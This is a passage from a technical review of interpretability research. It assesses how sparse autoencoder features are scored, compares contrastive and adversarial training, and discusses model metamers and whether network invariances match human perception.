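The claims in these studies depend heavily on automatic scores. Qin and colleagues used Clarity, the average similarity between all the images that activate a feature. They measured similarity with the original CLIP's representations, so a feature scores well if it groups images as a contrastively trained network does. This does not clearly favour Sparse CLIP over the autoencoder, whose features also come from a CLIP model. A greater concern is that Clarity favours features that few images activate. A feature that responded to only two nearly identical photographs would have a very high score, even if it had no general meaning. The sparser models had fewer active features per image, and that alone could raise their scores.

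Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, proposed a test for autoencoders in language models that needs no language model as a judge. GPT-4.1 wrote 5,000 pairs of short stories about 1,000 subjects. One story describes the subject in an extreme form and the other describes its opposite, such as an extremely powerful computer and a device that can calculate nothing. If $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the average activations of the features over the tokens of each story, the test computes

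$$C=\max_k|V_1-V_2|_k,\qquad I=\max_k\big|V_1+V_2-\overline{V_1+V_2}\big|_k$$

where $k$ runs over the features and the bar denotes the average over all story pairs. Before taking each maximum, Gulko and colleagues rescale the differences to make the features comparable. The contrastive score $C$ is high if some feature responds very differently to the two stories, and the independence score $I$ is high if some feature responds unusually strongly or weakly to this subject. The final score is $C+I-0.25\,S$, where $S$ is a penalty based on the number of active features.

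For 48 autoencoders, this score ranked 77.3 per cent of pairs in the same order as SAEBench, an existing benchmark that uses written descriptions and a language model as judge. Agreement was 70.1 per cent without the penalty, and a random ranking would agree on half of the pairs. Gulko and colleagues chose the factor 0.25 because it gave the best agreement on these autoencoders, so agreement on new ones may be lower.

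Each maximum comes from a single feature, so an autoencoder could score well even if only one of its thousands of features separated the stories and the rest were unintelligible. Even that feature might not represent the subject, as it might respond to failure or inactivity in general. The maximum also tends to rise with the number of features, even if the additional ones are no clearer, which may partly explain why autoencoders with 65,000 features scored higher than those with 4,000. Gulko and colleagues tried averaging over the features instead, but this agreed less well with SAEBench. They recommend using their test alongside others.

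### Whether such scores favour contrastive training

CE-Bench averages each feature over a whole story, so it would probably favour the temporal autoencoder. In a story of 100 tokens, a feature that responds to a single token with a strength of 10 averages 0.1, while a feature that responds to every token with a strength of 2 averages 2. The contrastive loss of Bhalla and colleagues rewards steady features of the second kind, but a feature that responds to a single word may be just as easy to name.

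Whether this happens in practice is unknown, since none of the six designs that Gulko and colleagues compared uses a contrastive loss. The other results give some reason for caution, because the largest gains came on measures close to the training objective. SCALPEL's training rewards activity on the target and not on the background, and its selectivity score measures the same thing. The temporal loss rewards similarity between neighbouring tokens, and its advantage disappeared when Bhalla and colleagues used written descriptions, which do not depend on a contrast between neighbouring tokens.

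A score that resembles the training objective can still be worth reporting, because it shows that the training worked. It is misleading when researchers treat it as a measure of how well people understand the features. A fairer comparison would score all the autoencoders on contrasts that none of them had seen in training, such as pairs of texts on the same topic that differ in tone.

### Whether the features drive decisions

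A feature may have a clear name and play no part in the output. For Sparse CLIP, the arithmetic of the last step settles part of this question. CLIP can classify a photograph by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a boxer", and the similarity is a sum with one term for each entry:

$$s=\sum_i z_i^{\text{image}}\,z_i^{\text{text}}$$

where both vectors have length 1. Suppose the photograph has 0.8 for "dog" and 0.6 for "grass", and the caption has 0.8 for "dog" and 0.6 for "boxing". The similarity is $0.8\times0.8=0.64$, and all of it comes from "dog". An ordinary CLIP model computes the same kind of sum, but its positive and negative terms cancel and its entries have no clear meaning. The breakdown is exact for this last step, though it doesn't explain how the network came to find a dog in the picture.

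Other evidence comes from changing the features. Qin and colleagues connected Sparse CLIP to a language model that answers questions about pictures. For 50,000 photographs, they set the features for the correct label to zero and raised those for another label chosen at random. The answers shifted from the correct label towards the other one. When they changed too many features or raised them too far, the language model produced abnormally long, corrupted answers.

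Bhalla and colleagues similarly raised the activations of 30 features of their temporal autoencoder while a language model was writing. The text took on the intended meaning and stayed more coherent than with other autoencoders, whose features often made the model repeat the same word. They note that this kind of test keeps a feature active throughout a text, and that their training already makes high-level features behave this way.

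Raising a feature shows that it can change the output, but not that the model normally relies on it. Removing a feature that is already active comes closer to showing that. The experiment by Zehavi and colleagues is therefore the strongest evidence here. When they subtracted features that the model's own activations had triggered, the model lost answers about particular authors, and contrastive training made that loss more selective. Individual features with higher selectivity scores generally gave better results, but some with similar scores had different effects because the score ignores the direction in which a feature pushes the model's activations.

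Verifying a feature's effect does not confirm that its name describes everything it represents. Setting Sparse CLIP's "dog rose" feature to zero would also remove evidence of rose hips. Someone who knew only the feature's name would not expect the model's answers about the fruit to change.

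## Using both together, and whether people see what the model sees

Researchers can combine contrastive and adversarial training by using an adversarially altered copy of an image as one of its positive examples. Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020) did this in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* to train robust networks without labels.

### An altered copy as a positive

Ordinary adversarial training needs labels because its attacker raises the classification loss. Kim and colleagues' attacker raises the contrastive loss instead. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be two randomly cropped and recoloured versions of one photograph. PGD alters $x_1$ within the budget to make a copy $\tilde x_1$ that is hard for the network to match with $x_2$. In the earlier dog-and-cat example, the attack might lower the similarity between the two crops from 0.8 to 0.3 and raise the similarity to the wolf from 0.2 to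 0.6. The loss would rise from 0.49 to 1.32, and the wolf would be a better match than the true positive.

The weight update then minimises

$$\ell\big(x_1;\{x_2,\tilde x_1\}\big)+\lambda\,\ell\big(\tilde x_1;\{x_2\}\big)$$

where $\ell(a;P)$ is the contrastive loss for anchor $a$ with the positives in $P$, and the negatives come from other photographs. The first term adds up the two positives inside the logarithm, which again favours the closer one, usually the unattacked crop. In the second term the attacked copy is itself the anchor, so the network cannot neglect it.

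Contrastive training alone teaches a network to ignore only the kinds of change that the experimenter builds into the pairs. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) found that self-supervised networks were no more invariant than supervised ones unless their training combined a contrastive loss with the relevant changes. When the two methods are combined, the attacker adds changes that nobody has to list in advance. Unlike ordinary adversarial training, the combination needs no labels, and it constrains the whole representation, including parts that a particular set of classes would not use.

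The table shows accuracies for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR10. The training attacks had an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, so the last column shows accuracy against a kind of attack not used in training. Kim and colleagues classified images with a linear classifier trained on the frozen contrastive networks.

| Training | Unaltered (%) | $\ell_\infty$ attack, $\varepsilon=8/255$ (%) | $\ell_2$ attack, $\varepsilon=0.5$ (%) |
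|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.82 | 0.00 | 12.96 |
| SimCLR | 91.25 | 0.63 | 2.08 |
| Supervised contrastive | 94.05 | 0.08 | 10.29 |
| Adversarial, with labels | 81.63 | 44.50 | 59.26 |
| Adversarial contrastive | 83.71 | 40.27 | 63.82 |
| Adversarial contrastive, linear classifier also trained on attacked images | 80.43 | 47.69 | 66.19 |

Contrastive training without an adversary gave almost no protection. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) describes evidence linking this weakness to false negatives, which are images of the same class that the loss pushes apart. False negatives cannot be the whole cause, because the supervised contrastive loss avoids them and did no better against the $\ell_\infty$ attack. *Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Examples* (2020) proposed a broader attack that accounts for all positive and negative pairs in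 a batch.

The combination roughly matched standard adversarial training on ResNet-18. On ResNet-50, its best accuracy under the $\ell_\infty$ attack was 45.33 per cent, compared with 46.76 for standard adversarial training and 53.49 for TRADES. The combination's apparent advantage against $\ell_2$ attacks is less certain, because even the ordinary network kept 12.96 per cent accuracy, whereas the stronger attacks of Ganz and colleagues reduced an ordinary ResNet-18 to zero at the same budget.

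### Two images with one representation

Kim and colleagues tested robustness, not explanations. One test more relevant to explanation examines a network's invariances, the changes to an input that leave its representation the same. More invariance is not always better. Kvinge and colleagues found that networks with random weights can be more invariant than trained ones. A network that gave every image the same representation would be invariant to everything. A network's invariances should instead match people's, so that two images with the same representation also look alike to a person.

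Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, call such inputs model metamers, after the physically different colours that people cannot tell apart. An experimenter builds one by optimisation:

1. Pass a photograph $x_t$, the target, through the network and record its representation $h(x_t)$.
2. Start from a different image $x_0$, the seed, which is usually static.
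3. Change the pixels along the gradient that reduces $\|h(x)-h(x_t)\|$, and leave the network's weights alone.
4. Repeat until the two representations almost coincide.

Suppose an image has two pixels and the network represents it by their sum, $h=x_1+x_2$. The target $(3,1)$ has $h=4$. The gradient changes both pixels equally, so a search from the seed $(0,0)$ ends at $(2,2)$, and one from $(0,2)$ ends at $(1,3)$. Both results match the target's sum, but each keeps the difference between its seed's two pixels. With a real network, the result likewise keeps whatever in the seed didn't need to change to match the target's representation.

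A CIFAR10 photograph consists of 3,072 values and a ResNet-18 represents it with 512 numbers, so there are always many images with the same representation for the search to find. The test is whether those images look alike.

### What each ingredient contributes

In *Exploring Alignment of Representations with Human Perception* (2021), Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues ran this test on networks of several designs. For each network, they rebuilt 100 test photographs twice, starting once from static and once from an unrelated photograph. Online workers then judged whether each result looked more like the test photograph or the starting image. Three workers completed each survey.

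For an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR10, people chose the target in 0.17 per cent of cases. The search had matched the representation, but the picture still looked like the seed. For an adversarially trained ResNet-18, they chose the target in 96.00 per cent of cases. The results on ImageNet were similar, with 0 to 5 per cent for ordinary networks and 93 to 99.5 per cent for robust ones. In a second survey, workers matched each result to one of three photographs. For ordinary networks, they matched correctly in 33 to 42 per cent of cases, close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing.

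Robustness alone did not determine whether people saw what the model saw. On CIFAR10, an adversarially trained VGG-16 was nearly as robust as the ResNet-18, but people chose the target in only 38.83 per cent of cases. Nanda and colleagues found no such gap between designs on ImageNet or CIFAR100, so the gap depends on the data as well as the design.

To compare more networks, they replaced the workers with LPIPS, the measure of perceptual similarity mentioned earlier, which compares two images by their activations in the early layers of another network. In a later version of the paper, they averaged the choices of four variants of LPIPS. These scores separate some of the ingredients for CIFAR10:

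- **Ordinary image alterations without an adversary.** Even with the strong cropping-free set from SimCLR (mirroring, colour distortion, greyscale and blur), supervised networks scored between 0 and 1 per cent.
- **An adversary without ordinary alterations.** An adversarially trained ResNet-18 scored 30.00 per cent.
- **Both.** The same design scored 76.50 per cent. For DenseNet-121, however, the ordinary alterations made no difference (93.50 per cent with them and 93.75 without).
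- **A contrastive loss as well.** A ResNet-18 trained with SimCLR and adversarial alterations scored highest in the early and middle parts of training, above the best supervised robust network.

The last result is the main evidence for combining the two methods, and it is weaker than the others. Nanda and colleagues reported it as a plot of scores during training, and the lead did not last to the end. The judgements came from LPIPS, since the human surveys covered only supervised networks. The two kinds of training also used different attackers. The contrastive attacker moved the representation as far as possible, and the test later involves matching that same representation, whereas the supervised attacker raised the classification loss. The advantage may therefore come from the attacker rather than the contrastive loss.

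Removing SimCLR's colour distortion hardly changed the score, although the distortion is crucial for its accuracy. Evidently, something that helps a network classify does not always make its invariances more like people's.

Adversarial training does not always help either. When Nanda and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a less compute-intensive form of adversarial training and an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the model scored zero, while one trained with an $\ell_2$ budget scored 51.00 per cent.

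### How the search affects the verdict

All these scores come from one kind of search, which follows the gradient and has no preference among the images that match. Nanda and colleagues also tried two others. One favours natural-looking images, for instance by requiring the match to survive small rotations and changes of scale. The other is an adversary that looks for a match as unlike the target as possible:

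$$\min_x\;\|h(x)-h(x_t)\|-\text{LPIPS}(x,x_t)$$

where LPIPS is the perceptual distance. The table gives the percentage of cases in which people or LPIPS chose the target, for networks trained on CIFAR10.

| Network | People, plain search | LPIPS, plain search | LPIPS, natural-looking search | LPIPS, adversarial search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, robust | 96.00 | 63.25 | 79.00 | 0.33 |
| DenseNet-121, robust | 98.67 | 82.75 | 86.25 | 1.33 |
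| InceptionV3, robust | 82.00 | 23.25 | 64.75 | 3.00 |
| VGG-16, robust | 38.83 | 0.25 | 41.41 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 0.17 | 0.00 | 21.09 | 1.33 |

The adversarial search made nearly every network look unlike people. The highest score was 14 per cent, for a robust ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and the network trained with both SimCLR and an adversary scored zero. The natural-looking search instead overstates how closely the networks resemble people, because some of the resemblance comes from the search itself. It reduced the gap between ResNet-18 and InceptionV3 from 40 points to 14.

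The claim that a network shares people's invariances therefore needs a qualification. For robust networks, the matches that a plain search finds usually look right to people, but other matches exist that apparently do not. In the same way, a network may withstand random noise but fail under an attack.

The adversarial result is also limited because the search maximises LPIPS distance, which is then used to evaluate the images. LPIPS is itself a neural network, so some of the images may be adversarial examples for it that would still look like the target to a person. The search also balances this distance against the match, so the match may be less exact. Human judgements would show whether these images look different from the target, but the surveys used only images from the plain search. *MAME*, a more recent method, uses people's responses to guide the search for metamers.

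LPIPS is also an imprecise substitute for human judgement under the plain search. The four robust CIFAR10 networks ranked in the same order with LPIPS as with people, but InceptionV3 scored 23.25 per cent with LPIPS and 82.00 per cent with people. On ImageNet, VGG-16 ranked first with LPIPS, while ResNet-50 ranked first with people.

### Metamers that people have to name

Feather and colleagues gave people a harder task, in which they saw one metamer without the original photograph and chose its category from 16 options. The researchers made the metamers by matching their representations to the photograph's at successive stages of each network, and kept a metamer only if the network also put it in the same class as the original.

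People's recognition of metamers from ten ordinary image networks fell from stage to stage and was near chance at the last. Four self-supervised networks, including SimCLR, did little better. Some had more recognisable metamers at intermediate stages, but those from the last stages looked like noise. A contrastive loss by itself therefore does not give a network human invariances.

Adversarial training made the metamers significantly more recognisable in all five networks that Feather and colleagues first tested, but training on random changes of the same size did not. Adding a smoothness term to the search for metamers of an ordinary AlexNet helped less than adversarial training, so adversarial training does more than remove fine speckle. Results were similar for networks that recognise spoken words, whose metamers improved most when the attack altered the simulated output of the ear instead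 of the raw sound.

The metamers from late stages were still harder to recognise than natural images, even with only 16 options to choose from. This is compatible with the scores above 90 per cent that Nanda and colleagues found. A blurred brown shape looks more like a photograph of a dog than static does, but a person who saw only the shape might not be able to name it.

It is not obvious why adversarial training should help at all, as Feather and colleagues pointed out. It stops a network from reacting to changes that people don't notice, while metamers expose changes that people notice and the network ignores. One possible link is the distance that the search has to cover. If a change of length 1 in the pixels moves the representation by at most $K$, then

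$$\|x-x_0\|\ge\frac{\|h(x_t)-h(x_0)\|}{K}$$

for any exact match $x$. Suppose the representations of seed and target are 20 apart. With $K=10$, a change of length 2 could be enough, and the result would still look like static. With $K=0.5$, the search must change the seed by at least 40, and in a robust network the gradients it follows tend to be perceptually aligned.

This can only be part of the explanation, because more robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were equally robust, but the one designed to avoid distortion when it shrinks its internal grids had much more recognisable metamers. Feather and colleagues also found that when people failed to recognise a network's metamers, other networks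 usually failed too. Many of the invariances are therefore specific to one network and not required by the task.

### Robust versions of CLIP

More recent work applies contrastive training first and adversarial training afterwards. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP, and of a self-supervised network named DINO, brought their similarity scores significantly closer to human judgements. The test measures how often a network agrees with people about which of two images is more similar to a reference image. The fine-tuned networks had the best results of any single network on such tests.

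This test uses images fixed in advance, so it measures agreement on typical comparisons and doesn't search for failures. A network could do well on it and still have metamers that look like static. The paper also used the robust networks to build images by direct optimisation, to explore which visual concepts affect their similarity scores. It did not vary the original training data, which may influence the results.

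### From shared invariances to a single decision

Metamers can make an explanation misleading. If a network gives a patch of static the same representation as a photograph of a boxer dog, its decision cannot depend on anything found only in the photograph. People would then misread a saliency map that highlights the dog's muzzle, because the network's evidence for "boxer" is also present in the static.

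Agreement is less informative. The layers above $h$ receive only $h$, so if two images match exactly at $h$, the whole difference between them has no effect on the output. But parts of that difference may matter. For example, if $h$ is the sum of two pixels, the images $(3,1)$ and $(1,3)$ match although both pixels differ. Changing either pixel alone would still change $h$, so the match doesn't show that the pixels are irrelevant.

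Shared invariances also don't show which of the remaining properties the network used. Suppose two networks have the same representation, with one number for the dog and one for the grass. The first network's final layer gives "boxer" a weight of 1 for the dog and 0 for the grass, and the second reverses these weights, so the first recognises boxers by the dog and the second by the grass. But every matched pair for one network is also a matched pair for the other, so they get identical scores in any such test at that layer.

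The people in these studies judged what pictures looked like or showed, but did not have to predict what a network would do. Participants in the study by Zimmermann and colleagues came closer, since they predicted the activity of single units, though not the network's decisions.
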